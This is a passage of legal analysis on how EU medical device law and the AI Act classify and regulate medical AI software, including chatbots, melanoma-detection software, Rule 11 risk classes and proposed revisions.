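A general-purpose chatbot that discusses a user's symptoms passes the first three questions in the guidance because it is software, it produces new information, and it does so for one person. Whether it is a medical device therefore depends on its purpose. The preamble to the MDR excludes general-purpose software even when people use it in health care. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* applies this rule to ChatGPT, reasoning that a general tool does not become a device merely because it can answer medical questions or someone else uses it for medicine.

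Companies strengthen this position with disclaimers. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health*, an article from March 2026, describes how the makers of general assistants disclaim medical advice in their terms of service while consumers use the assistants for diagnosis and treatment. Its legal examples come from outside the EU, but *Emerging shadow health systems*, published in June 2026, makes the same criticism of the MDR. A disclaimer works only because it is one of the manufacturer's own statements about the intended use, and only as long as the other statements agree with it.

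The same model can therefore fall inside or outside device law depending on who sells it and how. OpenAI offered GPT-4 as a general-purpose model, but the company behind "AI Doctor" presented it to users as a medical expert, so that company, not OpenAI, would be the manufacturer of the resulting device. *Regulatory gaps in AI-powered medical chatbots* (2025), from the Law for Health and Life research group at the University of Amsterdam, similarly contrasts confIAnce, a medical chatbot whose developers dealt with EU and Swiss device rules, with the growing reliance on general tools that have not gone through the same process.

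The audience matters as well as the claims. *Reaching the last mile* (2026), a study of chatbots for patients, gives the example of advice to take a daily walk. This is wellness advice for the general public, but it may be therapy in a chatbot for stroke survivors that presents walking as a way to recover movement. The study also advises developers to assume that a chatbot is a device if a hospital offers it to patients at discharge as part of follow-up care, even when it gives only general information. This is more cautious than the MDCG's guidance, which excludes generic information not directed at individual patients.

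ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, is a hard case for the rule. It is a separate space within ChatGPT where users can add their own health data and ask about them. Team Consulting's *Regulation by design* (2026) quotes its disclaimer, "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". This is harder to accept than a disclaimer for ordinary ChatGPT, because a product made for health questions and personal records is not general-purpose in the way a word processor is. OpenAI could reply that people have many reasons to look at their health data, such as planning meals or preparing for an appointment.

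No EU court or authority had to decide this at the launch, because OpenAI did not offer the product in the EU. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed the product would stay unavailable in the UK and the EU until the company had worked through additional compliance measures. *Emerging shadow health systems* takes the exclusion as a sign that providers expect trouble in this grey area. That may be right, but concerns about data protection in health records could also explain it. Health Law Blog Sweden (2026), a legal commentary from Lund University, named privacy among its main concerns.

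Several scholars think the law should look at what a chatbot does. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, from December 2025, argues that language models which act like therapists should count as medical devices, and cites documented harms, including suicides. Martin (2026), a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues under American law that ChatGPT Health's real intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms, despite its disclaimer. *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care*, an article from October 2026, explains that a fixed purpose fits these products badly because a patient can lead the same chatbot within minutes from explaining a word in a pathology report to estimating the chance that the cancer will return, or to recommending an operation. The medical use arises during the conversation, and the manufacturer may never have described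 it.

Their argument is a strong criticism of the law but a weaker interpretation of it. If every program that can produce medical advice were a device, the maker of any capable general model would have to prove its performance for a range of uses that nobody can list. A narrower rule could cover products that their makers design or promote for health questions. That would include "AI Doctor" and probably ChatGPT Health, but not a general assistant that someone happens to ask about a rash.

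### A test of device-like advice

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether instructions can keep a general model from acting like a medical device. They used the 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. Their criteria were based on American guidance, under which a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction in an emergency counts as a device function. They told each model that it was supporting a doctor's office, that it was not authorised as a device, and that it must not give such instructions.

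The researchers then presented cases from five specialties. For each case, they asked first about preventive care, then about an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. Finally, they added a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. They ran every case five times, which gave 25 answers per model for each type of request. They then repeated the experiment with 48 examples from the American guidance added to the instructions. The table shows the share of answers that contained device-like advice.

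| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Plea from the intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The zeros for Llama-3 are based only on its final answers. Without the examples, it sometimes began to give device-like advice on preventive care and then replaced the text with a refusal. Weissman and colleagues judged all the models' suggestions clinically appropriate. Some were things any bystander should do, such as giving naloxone for an overdose, while others, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, required a trained clinician. A model would have scored better on this test by refusing to help in a cardiac arrest, even though refusing would have been worse for the patient.

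Newer models have replaced these two, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The study also measured output without considering what the makers intended, so it does not show that either model was a medical device under EU law. It is relevant to the Court's second condition because it shows that a general model can perform a medical function even when instructed not to. A company therefore cannot assume that its model's output will stay within the limits set by a disclaimer.

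Users may not see the disclaimer either. EMARKETER, a market research company, reported on a study in which 26% of AI answers to medical questions carried a warning in 2022 and only 1% in 2025. The study did not count advice to consult a doctor as a warning. The terms of service and advertising probably matter more than individual answers in deciding whether the software is a medical device, because the answers are not obviously labels, instructions or sales material. A disclaimer can therefore keep its legal effect after it has largely disappeared from the answers.

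### Devices that hospitals make for themselves

A hospital that builds a diagnostic assistant on a general-purpose model gives it a medical purpose, and so becomes the manufacturer of a device. Article 5(5) of the MDR spares it most of the regulation if it makes the device and uses it only within the institution. The hospital then needs no CE marking and no notified body. It must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the MDR, and these further conditions:

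- It does not transfer the device to another legal entity.
- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
- It justifies in writing that no equivalent device on the market meets the specific needs of its patients, or meets them well enough.
- It documents the design, production, performance and intended purpose in enough detail for an authority to check them, and follows that documentation.
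- It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and explains any safety requirement the device does not fully meet.
- It explains to the authority on request why it makes and uses the device.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.

Only health institutions can use the exemption. The MDR defines these as organisations whose primary purpose is to treat patients or promote public health. Gyms and spas do not qualify, nor does a software company that works closely with a hospital. The exemption also excludes production on an industrial scale, though the MDR does not define the term. Member states can inspect the institutions and restrict particular types of in-house device.

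The exemption also covers modifications, which offers one way around the obstacle to local retraining. Suppose a hospital treats mostly patients with dark skin and finds that the melanoma software on the market has a sensitivity of 52% for them. The hospital could argue that the product does not perform well enough to meet its patients' needs and, if the supplier's licence allows it, retrain the model on its own photographs. It would then have to show with its own test data that the new version is safe and performs better.

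Under the condition about equivalent devices, the hospital loses its justification for its own version if a company later certifies software that works equally well for these patients. The hospital also cannot pass its model to a separate legal entity, such as a neighbouring hospital, even free of charge, without taking it through the full procedure. Annex I requires software to perform repeatably and reliably, which is harder to ensure when the software is built on an outside supplier's language model. If the supplier changes the model remotely, the hospital's documentation may describe a version that no longer exists.

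## Assigning the risk class

Once a manufacturer has established that its software is a medical device, it must determine the risk class, again from the intended purpose. The most important boundary for software is between class I and class IIa, because a notified body is needed from class IIa upwards. The AI Act's high-risk duties also usually don't apply to class I software. According to *Most SaMD to be reclassified as MDR Class 1*, an article on software as a medical device (SaMD) by the training firm deGrandson, a notified body's services cost a six-figure sum that start-ups and university spin-offs cannot afford.

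### The branches of Rule 11

Rule 11, in Annex VIII of the MDR, has three branches:

| What the software is for | Starting class | When the class rises |
|---|---|---|
| Providing information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa | IIb if a decision may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention; III if it may cause death or an irreversible deterioration |
| Monitoring physiological processes | IIa | IIb for vital parameters, such as breathing or heart rate, if changes in them could mean immediate danger |
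| Anything else | I | Never under this rule |

In the first branch, the harm comes from what people do with the information. The MDCG therefore asks what harm could follow if someone acted on a wrong result, and whether that harm is reasonably likely. It assigns class IIa to software that measures the stiffness of arteries to detect possible disease.

The monitoring branch covers less software than its wording suggests, because most software that monitors a patient also provides information for decisions and so falls under the first branch. The MDCG reserves the monitoring branch for software that only monitors, and gives it the same class as a hardware monitor that does the same job. Software for continuous surveillance of vital signs in intensive care is in class IIb, and software for readings at home or during a routine check-up is in class IIa.

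### When several rules apply

Other rules in Annex VIII may also apply to the same program, which is then placed in the highest resulting class. For example, an app that calculates fertile days is in class I if its maker offers it to people who want to conceive, but in class IIb if it is offered as contraception, because a separate rule covers contraceptives.

Software that drives or influences hardware takes at least the hardware's class. The MDCG combines this principle with Rule 11 in an example close to the melanoma software. In it, a program controls a near-infrared laser scanner and analyses the images for melanoma. The scanner is in class IIa, so the program must be in at least that class. But the program also provides information for diagnosing cancer, which puts it in class III under Rule 11, and the higher class applies.

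Rule 22 puts treatment devices in class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. This includes a system that measures blood glucose, calculates the insulin dose and makes a pump deliver it, and software that adapts therapy for depression to its own assessment of the patient. If a specialist uses the software's output to choose the therapy, the MDCG puts the software in class IIa, two classes lower.

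The IVDR has no special rule for software. A program that only operates an analyser takes the analyser's class, which can be A, the lowest. The class of independent software depends on the test it performs:

- Software that interprets HIV antibody tests is in class D.
- Software that sorts cervical smears into normal and suspicious is in class C.
- Software that estimates the risk of Down syndrome is in class C.

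Software that looks for melanoma in slides of removed tissue would also be in class C, by analogy with the cervical smears. Manufacturers can self-declare most class A products, but products in the other three classes require a notified body.

### The international matrix

Lawmakers modelled Rule 11 on a scheme from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. The scheme, from 2014, combines the patient's situation with the significance of the software's output. A situation is critical if a correct and timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death or lasting disability. The output can have three levels of significance:

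- It treats or diagnoses.
- It drives clinical management, which means that it aids a diagnosis or treatment, sorts patients by urgency or picks up early signs of disease.
- It informs clinical management, which means that it sets out options or gathers information without prompting action in the near term.

The MDCG translates the scheme into MDR classes. The table includes its examples where it gives one:

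| Situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III: diagnosis from images in acute stroke | IIb: app that detects abnormal heartbeats and alerts a physician | IIa: ranked list of chemotherapy options |
| Serious | IIb: depression score based on symptoms | IIa: output that a specialist uses to choose a cognitive therapy | IIa |
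| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Manufacturers find the matrix easier to use than the bare rule, but the two can give different results. Under Rule 11, the class depends only on the harm a decision may cause, not on whether the software drives or informs that decision. The wrong chemotherapy can kill a patient, so the wording of the rule would support class III for the ranked list of drugs. The MDCG puts the list in class IIa because it only informs. This is also hard to reconcile with the heartbeat app, which counts as driving because it guides a physician towards a diagnosis, much as the ranked list guides a physician towards a treatment.

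The MDCG describes the table as illustrative, so a notified body that relies on the wording of the rule may arrive at a higher class than a manufacturer that relies on the table.

### Why so little software is in class I

The directives that applied until May 2021 had no separate rule for software and treated it as an active device, meaning one that depends on a source of energy. The general rules for active devices mainly concerned hardware that delivers energy or substances, diagnoses directly or monitors vital processes. Much of the software that analysed existing data therefore fell into class I, and its makers declared conformity themselves.

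Rule 11 reversed this because, according to the MDCG, software mostly harms people indirectly, through wrong, incomplete or late information, and the older rules were not written for that kind of harm. But lawmakers worded the first branch so broadly that it covers almost all medical device software. The MDCG reads "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" as describing how all medical device software works, so it applies this branch even to software that estimates the risk of a future disease.

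Little software remains in class I. The MDCG's two examples are the app for people who want to conceive and software that turns symbols into speech for people who have difficulty communicating, for instance because of cerebral palsy. The best argument for changing the rule is that a program that helps patients manage a mild allergy would normally start in class IIa, although a mistake would rarely do much damage.

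### The Commission's new text

The device revision proposal of December 2025 rewrites Rule 11. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from the imaging and health IT association, quotes the new wording. It covers software whose output "confers a clinical benefit" and serves a purpose such as diagnosis, treatment, monitoring or prediction. Such software is in class I unless its output is for a disease or condition in one of these circumstances:

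| Class | Circumstances |
|---|---|
| IIa | A non-serious situation; or driving clinical management in a serious situation; or informing it in a serious or critical one |
| IIb | A serious situation with a risk of causing serious deterioration or a surgical intervention; or driving clinical management in a critical situation |
| III | A critical situation with a risk of causing death or irreversible deterioration |

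The proposal would move the terms of the international matrix from non-binding guidance into law. RAPS reported that Alkhayat, who presented the change for the Commission, said it should match the class more closely to clinical risk and avoid classifying software needlessly high.

### Whether class I would grow

deGrandson predicts that the vast majority of medical device software would drop to class I and no longer need a notified body. COCIR argues that the exceptions leave class I empty. Both start from the same sentence, which makes class I the default.

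The wording favours COCIR. The default applies to software for a disease or condition. Every situation is critical, serious or non-serious, and the exceptions cover all three, so any such software meets at least one exception. Even a program for seasonal allergies would be in class IIa, because an allergy is a condition and the situation is non-serious. deGrandson's prediction also contradicts its own summary of the proposal, which puts non-serious situations in class IIa.

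A few products might still reach class I by another route. An app for people who want to conceive does not necessarily concern a disease or condition, so the new Rule 11 might not cover it. Rule 13 assigns class I to active devices that no other rule covers, and software counts as an active device. Unless the revision changes Rule 13, the app would probably stay in class I. This route would preserve only a small part of today's class I and would not add new products.

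However, the literal reading would leave part of one exception with almost no effect. That part puts software that drives clinical management in a critical situation in class IIb. But a critical situation usually involves a risk of death, so another exception puts the same software in class III, and the higher class prevails. Lawmakers rarely intend their words to have no effect, so it makes sense to look for another reading.

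In the IMDRF's matrix, software for non-serious situations is in the second-lowest of four categories only if it treats or diagnoses. If it drives or informs clinical management, it is in the lowest. The Commission's list follows the same order, but leaves out the words "treats or diagnoses" where it names only a situation. If those words were restored, each exception would have a purpose, and software that drives or informs clinical management in non-serious situations would be in class I.

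This is probably closer to what the Commission meant, given its stated aim and its choice of class I as the default. It still would not support deGrandson's prediction, because all the examples in the MDCG's matrix concern serious or critical situations and would stay in class IIa or higher. Programs such as an allergy diary that suggests when to see a doctor would move to class I, but software for stroke, cancer or depression would not. Neither deGrandson nor COCIR estimates how many products would change class.

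COCIR also objects that the difference between driving and informing is too vague for a statute. A manufacturer can lower its product's class by writing "informs" in the intended purpose, while a competitor with a similar product writes "drives". The objection is sound, but COCIR is wrong to warn that the distinction would decide which software stays in class I, because informing in a serious or critical situation already leads to class IIa under the proposal. The choice of verb would mainly decide between class IIa and class IIb, and the notified body could question it.

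The proposal also does not make clear whether the risk in "risk of causing" must come from the software's output, the disease or the situation as a whole. If the risk from the disease counts, nearly all cancer software is in class III, because almost any cancer carries a risk of death. If the risk from the output counts, an assessor has to judge how likely a wrong result is to cause a death, and a doctor who checks the result makes a death less likely.

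The new rule could even raise the class of some software. The version that COCIR quotes has no separate branch for monitoring. Software that only monitors vital signs in intensive care is now in class IIb, but on a literal reading it would move to class III, because the patients are in a critical situation and may die.

### COCIR's alternative

COCIR would keep the three situations, but instead of distinguishing driving from informing, it would ask whether the manufacturer intends a health professional to oversee the use of the output.

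| Situation | With professional oversight | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | IIa | III |
| Serious | IIa | IIb |
| Non-serious | I | I |

This would put some software in class I. COCIR's examples, which it takes from the IMDRF, include software that predicts migraines, detects disorders of eye movement or helps manage cholesterol. Software that helps professionals predict sepsis, read scans for signs of colon cancer or detect a stroke would be in class IIa. Software that patients use without oversight to calculate insulin doses or detect irregular heartbeats would be in class IIb.

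COCIR argues that an authority can check oversight more easily than it can interpret a verb such as "drive" or "inform". It can ask whether a qualified person sees the result before anyone acts on it, and whether that person can reject or correct it. The argument has some merit, because an assessor can test whether a program withholds a dose until a doctor approves it, but cannot test in the same way whether it "drives" or "informs".

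COCIR's alternative would also lower the class of many products that its members sell. Software that diagnoses acute stroke from images is in class III under the MDCG's guidance, but would be in class IIa under COCIR's text if a professional oversees its use. COCIR replies that all devices must meet the MDR's safety and performance requirements, whatever their class. This is true, but the class determines how closely an outsider checks that a device meets them.

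The main difficulty is that oversight may be only a formality. A radiologist with hundreds of scans to read may approve the software's results almost automatically. COCIR recognises this risk and says oversight must be "real and effective, not merely nominal or retrospective". But it puts this condition in its explanation, not in its proposed legal text, which mentions only "healthcare professional oversight". Regulators would have to define that term in guidance, although COCIR criticises the Commission for leaving its own key terms to guidance.

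COCIR's own definition is also generous. It covers a professional who approves each result, but also one who only supervises the system over time, for example with a dashboard that shows whether performance is drifting. Suppose a dermatologist watches such a dashboard for the phone version of the melanoma software. If 50 of 10,000 photographs show a melanoma, software with a sensitivity of 90% misses five. The dashboard shows the expected 90%, so the dermatologist has no reason to step in, and no doctor looks at those five photographs. The software could still drop from class III to class IIa, even though the supervision gives those five patients no added protection.

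A manufacturer can also choose this wording just as freely as "informs". The text depends on whether the manufacturer intends oversight, and a sentence in the instructions may be enough to show this. The manufacturer does not control hospital staffing. A stricter version could require the software to withhold each result in a critical situation until a professional approves it. This would not ensure that the professional thinks carefully, but it would at least exclude the dashboard.

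COCIR offers a second version without class III, which it actually prefers. Software for serious or critical situations would be in class IIb without oversight and in class IIa with it. COCIR gives these reasons:

- The EU's device database, EUDAMED, contained only three class III software products in April 2026, all for programming implanted nerve stimulators.
- Hardware that diagnosed melanoma or stroke would only be in class IIb.
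- Class III normally requires a clinical investigation, meaning a study of the device on people, although tests on existing images may give better evidence about diagnostic software.

The comparison with hardware is persuasive, since a missed melanoma is equally dangerous whichever product was used. The count from the database is weaker evidence. The MDCG puts software for diagnosing stroke in class III, so we would expect the database to list some in that class. It may list none because products are still sold under the old directives, because manufacturers and notified bodies have agreed on lower classes, or because companies have not entered this market, and none of these explanations shows that the risk is low.

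### The melanoma software under each text

For each version of the melanoma software, the table gives the most likely class first:

| Text | Dermatologists' version | Phone version | Main point of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Rule 11 | III, possibly IIb | III, possibly IIb | Whether the estimate is a diagnosis or only drives clinical management |
| Proposal, read literally | III, possibly IIb | III, possibly IIb | Whether a suspicious mole is a critical or a serious situation |
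| Proposal, read with the matrix | IIb, possibly IIa or III | III, possibly IIb | Whether the estimate diagnoses, drives or informs |
| COCIR's main text | IIa | III, possibly IIa | Whether a doctor's involvement counts as oversight |
| COCIR's version without class III | IIa | IIb, possibly IIa | The same |

Under the current rule, the MDCG's laser scanner example points to class III for both versions, because it concerns the diagnosis of the same cancer. The manufacturer could argue for class IIb for the dermatologists' version, since the estimate only helps a doctor who also examines the lesion. Class IIa would be hard to defend, because the dermatologist uses the estimate to decide whether to cut out the lesion, and Rule 11 puts software in at least class IIb if a decision based on it may cause a surgical intervention.

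The manufacturer of the phone version could argue that the software only sorts people by urgency, because it advises those with a high estimate to see a doctor. The IMDRF counts such sorting as driving clinical management, which would lead to class IIb. This argument holds for the moles that the software flags but is weak for the others, because a user with a low estimate may decide not to see a doctor, and the software has then in effect ruled out cancer. An assessor who considers missed melanomas will therefore tend towards class III.

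COCIR puts an app for patients that detects melanoma from smartphone images in class III without professional oversight and in class IIa with it. Advice to see a doctor should not count as oversight, since no professional reviews the results of users who ignore the advice. The app could qualify for class IIa if a dermatologist checked every photograph before the user saw an estimate, but this would be a different and more expensive service.

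In class IIa, the notified body reviews only a sample of a manufacturer's files, but if this company makes only the melanoma software, the body will review that file, as it would in class III. The choice of class would matter more in this respect for a manufacturer with 30 similar programs, because most of its files might go unread in a given year under class IIa. For this company, class III would still bring more frequent reporting and, as a rule, a clinical investigation.

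### Parliament and the Council

The Commission's text needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states. The Council's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that governments welcomed better coordination between authorities on classification. Several wanted simpler procedures to avoid a backlog of disputed cases at EU level. Better coordination could reduce differences between countries, but it would not remove an ambiguity in the rule itself.

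Parliament's health committee has since approved its amendments. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes them as largely retaining the Commission's proposal, but this description is too general to show whether the committee kept the wording of Rule 11. A vote of the full Parliament was due in December, according to the Spanish medical news report *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (Redacción Médica, 2026).

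The Council announced its own negotiating position on 8 December. *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives the main points as recertification, AI, cybersecurity and supply, and does not mention a change to Rule 11. Parliament had not yet adopted its position at that point, and the two institutions still have to negotiate a common text, so the wording of the rule is not yet settled. Manufacturers have to classify their software under the current Rule 11 until a new version takes effect, which deGrandson does not expect before 2027.

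## Deciding whether the AI Act treats the device as high-risk

A device's risk class largely determines whether it is also a high-risk AI system, which would give its manufacturer a second set of duties. The software must first be an AI system, which the AI Act defines as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A model trained on photographs clearly fits this definition, but a calculator that applies a dosing formula its programmers wrote out in full probably doesn't, although it may well be a medical device.

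### The two conditions for devices

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets both of these conditions:

- It is itself a product under one of the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or its provider intends it as a safety component of such a product.
- That law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

The MDR and IVDR are in Section A of Annex I, so the Act's duties apply directly to devices. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B but left devices in Section A, and lawmakers are still negotiating whether to move them too.

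Medical device software meets the first condition because the program is itself the product. The second depends on the device class. The MDCG sets out the results in MDCG 2025-6, its joint guidance on the two laws:

| Device | Notified body needed? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, ordinary | No | No |
| MDR class I, sterile, measuring or reusable surgical | Yes | Yes |
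| MDR class IIa, IIb or III | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class B, C or D | Yes | Yes |
| In-house device under Article 5(5) | No | No |

Class IIa software therefore carries the same AI Act duties as class III software. High-risk status does not raise a device's class, but a change of class can alter its AI Act status. If a new Rule 11 moved an allergy diary from class IIa to class I, the diary would also stop being high-risk AI. Both versions of the melanoma software are high-risk, because neither falls below class IIa under the current rule or any of the proposed ones.

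In-house devices need no notified body, so the MDCG concludes that they are not high-risk. A company that sells a retrained melanoma model must meet the Act's requirements for training data and logging, while a hospital that retrains the same model for its own patients need not. The MDCG acknowledges that in-house AI can carry inherent risks and has promised further guidance. The Act's bans on certain practices still apply to hospitals, and a hospital loses the exclusion from the high-risk category if it breaks the conditions for in-house devices in Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation.

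### What counts as a safety component

AI inside a larger product, such as a scanner or an infusion pump, may be high-risk if it is a safety component. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed the definition of that term. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component.

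Lawmakers kept a second test that overrides these exclusions. A component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, an MRI scanner might contain one AI function that saves electricity between scans and another that removes noise from the images. The manufacturer could describe both as performance optimisation. A failure of the first would raise the hospital's electricity bill, but if the second erases a small tumour from an image, a doctor may miss the cancer, so it is probably still a safety component.

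The change therefore exempts conveniences such as voice-controlled menus but little that affects a diagnosis. It doesn't affect the melanoma software, which is itself a device and so can be high-risk without being a safety component.

### Health uses in Annex III

The second route to high-risk status depends on what people use the system for, whether or not it is a device. Annex III of the Act lists uses in areas such as employment, education and essential services. Three entries bear most directly on health:

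- Classifying emergency calls, dispatching ambulances and other emergency services or setting their priorities, and triaging patients in emergency care.
- Evaluating, for a public authority, whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, including health care, or whether to reduce or withdraw them.
- Assessing risks and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

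An insurer's pricing model does not diagnose or treat anyone, so it is not a medical device, and the high-risk duties apply to it only because of Annex III. The check before sale is lighter under Annex III. The MDCG notes that providers assess their own compliance for all listed uses except some in biometrics.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes a system that does not materially influence decisions. The system must meet at least one of these conditions:

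- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment on the list.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies, without needing approval in advance. The provider must document its reasons, show them to an authority on request and register the system in an EU database. A program that removes duplicate applications for home nursing could probably qualify.

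The exemption is less useful for triage and insurance, because it never covers a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including health. This definition covers software that uses patients' records to estimate who needs treatment first, and a model that sets a premium from an applicant's medical history. The exemption also applies only to Annex III, so a manufacturer of class IIa software cannot use it, even if the software performs a narrow task.

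Some products fall under both routes, such as an emergency triage system that is also a medical device. The European Union confirmed in the Omnibus that such a system must go through the assessment that device law requires. It is less clear whether the system is high-risk if a hospital builds it for its own use. The MDCG writes that in-house devices are not high-risk, but its reasoning concerns only the need for a notified body. Annex III has no exception for in-house systems, so an in-house triage system is probably high-risk.

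### What the high-risk duties add to device law

Device law already covers much of what the AI Act requires. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, sets out the duties as they now stand. The table compares them with device law, largely following the MDCG's guidance.

| Duty | What device law already requires | What the AI Act adds |
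|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A continuing process to find and reduce safety risks | Risks to fundamental rights, attention to children and other vulnerable groups, and tests against thresholds set in advance |
| Data governance and bias | Robust clinical data that represent the intended use | Quality criteria for training, validation and test data, and a search for biases and gaps |
| Logging | Identifiers that trace a device through the supply chain | Automatic records of how the system operates |
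| Transparency | Clear information on purpose, performance and risks | Declared accuracy and, where appropriate, results for particular groups and help in explaining outputs |
| Human oversight | Safe design and the reduction of user error | A design that lets people monitor, disregard, override or stop the system |
| Accuracy and robustness | Reliable, repeatable performance and IT security | Defences against manipulated training data and inputs, and against feedback loops in systems that keep learning |
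| Quality management | A documented system suited to the device's class and type | Procedures for acquiring, labelling, storing and filtering data |

The data requirements probably add the most to existing device law. Device law mainly concerns evidence that the finished product works, whereas Article 10 of the Act also regulates the data used to develop it. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the people and places for which the provider intends the system.

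In the earlier example, the melanoma software had a sensitivity of only 52% for patients with dark skin, measured on 50 cases. Under the Act, the manufacturer would have to look for such a gap, take appropriate measures to reduce it and, where appropriate, state the lower figure in the instructions. The Act does not set a minimum number of patients from each group or a maximum difference between groups, so the notified body would have to judge whether 50 cases are enough.

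The manufacturer can only measure the gap if it knows which patients have dark skin, but data protection law restricts the use of data on health and ethnic origin. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Providers must restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. Lawmakers wanted companies to be able to start before the high-risk duties apply. Hospitals that use the systems may also process such data under similar conditions, so a clinic could check whether the melanoma software works for its own patients, although the article does not require it to.

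Logs can help a manufacturer investigate errors and detect drift. Article 12 requires them to record events that help identify risks and monitor the system after sale, but it does not require each entry to contain the patient's image or the exact estimate. A log without them might show when a clinic used the melanoma software, but not why the software missed a cancer.

Under the duty of human oversight, the provider must supply the system in a way that helps the people overseeing it stay aware of their tendency to trust its output too much, and that lets them decide not to use it. The MDCG warns that more human control is not always safer. Stopping a highly autonomous surgical system during a critical part of an operation could put the patient at risk, so the design should not allow it.

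Oversight works less well for the phone version of the melanoma software. The Act requires deployers to appoint competent overseers. Deployers are organisations or people who use a system under their authority, except those who use it for personal, non-professional purposes. A person who photographs a mole at home is therefore not a deployer, and lacks the medical training to question the estimate. The company might count as the deployer if it runs the software as an online service, but otherwise nobody has to appoint a trained overseer.

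The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not set a particular sensitivity or specificity. The manufacturer must declare the device's accuracy figures, and the clinical evaluation under device law remains the main test of whether they are good enough for patients.

The list of duties for devices may still become shorter. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt legal acts that specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because a product law in Section A already gives equal or better protection. These limits must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection, and Parliament or the Council can block them. They are likely to cover risk management and quality management, which have close equivalents in device law, and less likely to cover the rules on training data.

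### The duties of hospitals

Under the AI Act, a hospital that uses a high-risk system has duties of its own. It must:

- use the system according to its instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them;
- monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities;
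- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
- tell affected staff and their representatives before using the system at work.

A dermatology clinic would therefore have to use the type of camera that the instructions specify, and check whether results worsened after it bought a new camera. The Commission's power to limit overlapping requirements doesn't cover these duties.

Hospitals must also tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. Public hospitals, and private ones that provide public services, must assess such a system's likely effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Neither duty applies to a system that is high-risk only because it is a device. A hospital must therefore tell patients that AI helped to decide their place in the emergency queue, but this rule doesn't require a dermatologist to tell patients that AI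 assessed their mole. National rules on informed consent may still require the dermatologist to tell them.

Hospitals also have to support the AI literacy of staff who work with AI systems, high-risk or not. The original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as they could. The Omnibus instead requires them to take measures to support literacy, and made clear that they need not guarantee any particular level for each employee.

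### One technical file and one notified body

Article 11 of the Act requires a single set of technical documentation that covers both laws, and the manufacturer may add the AI requirements to its existing risk management and quality management systems. In the file for the melanoma software, for example, the description of the test photographs could support both the clinical evaluation and the search for bias. The Omnibus also provides for a simplified documentation form for small and medium-sized companies, and notified bodies must accept this form.

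The notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the assessment procedure in device law. The existing sampling rules still apply, according to the MDCG, so high-risk status under the Act does not guarantee that an outsider examines each product's training data.

A notified body for devices can assess AI requirements if the authorities have already checked that it meets certain conditions in the AI Act, including that it is independent and has enough staff who know about AI. It must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The designation specifies which kinds of product and technology the body may assess. For the melanoma software, the designation would have to cover medical devices and AI that processes images.

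The Omnibus is unclear about what happens after that deadline. Its preamble describes the temporary power to assess AI as lasting 18 months, so the power would end more than six months before the duties for devices begin. The article only sets a deadline for applying and does not require a body to stop assessing AI while it waits for a decision. The article takes precedence over the preamble, so a body that applies on time can probably continue.

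### When the duties start

The European Parliament approved the final text of the Omnibus on 16 June 2026, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties for Annex III uses would have begun.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
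| Uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
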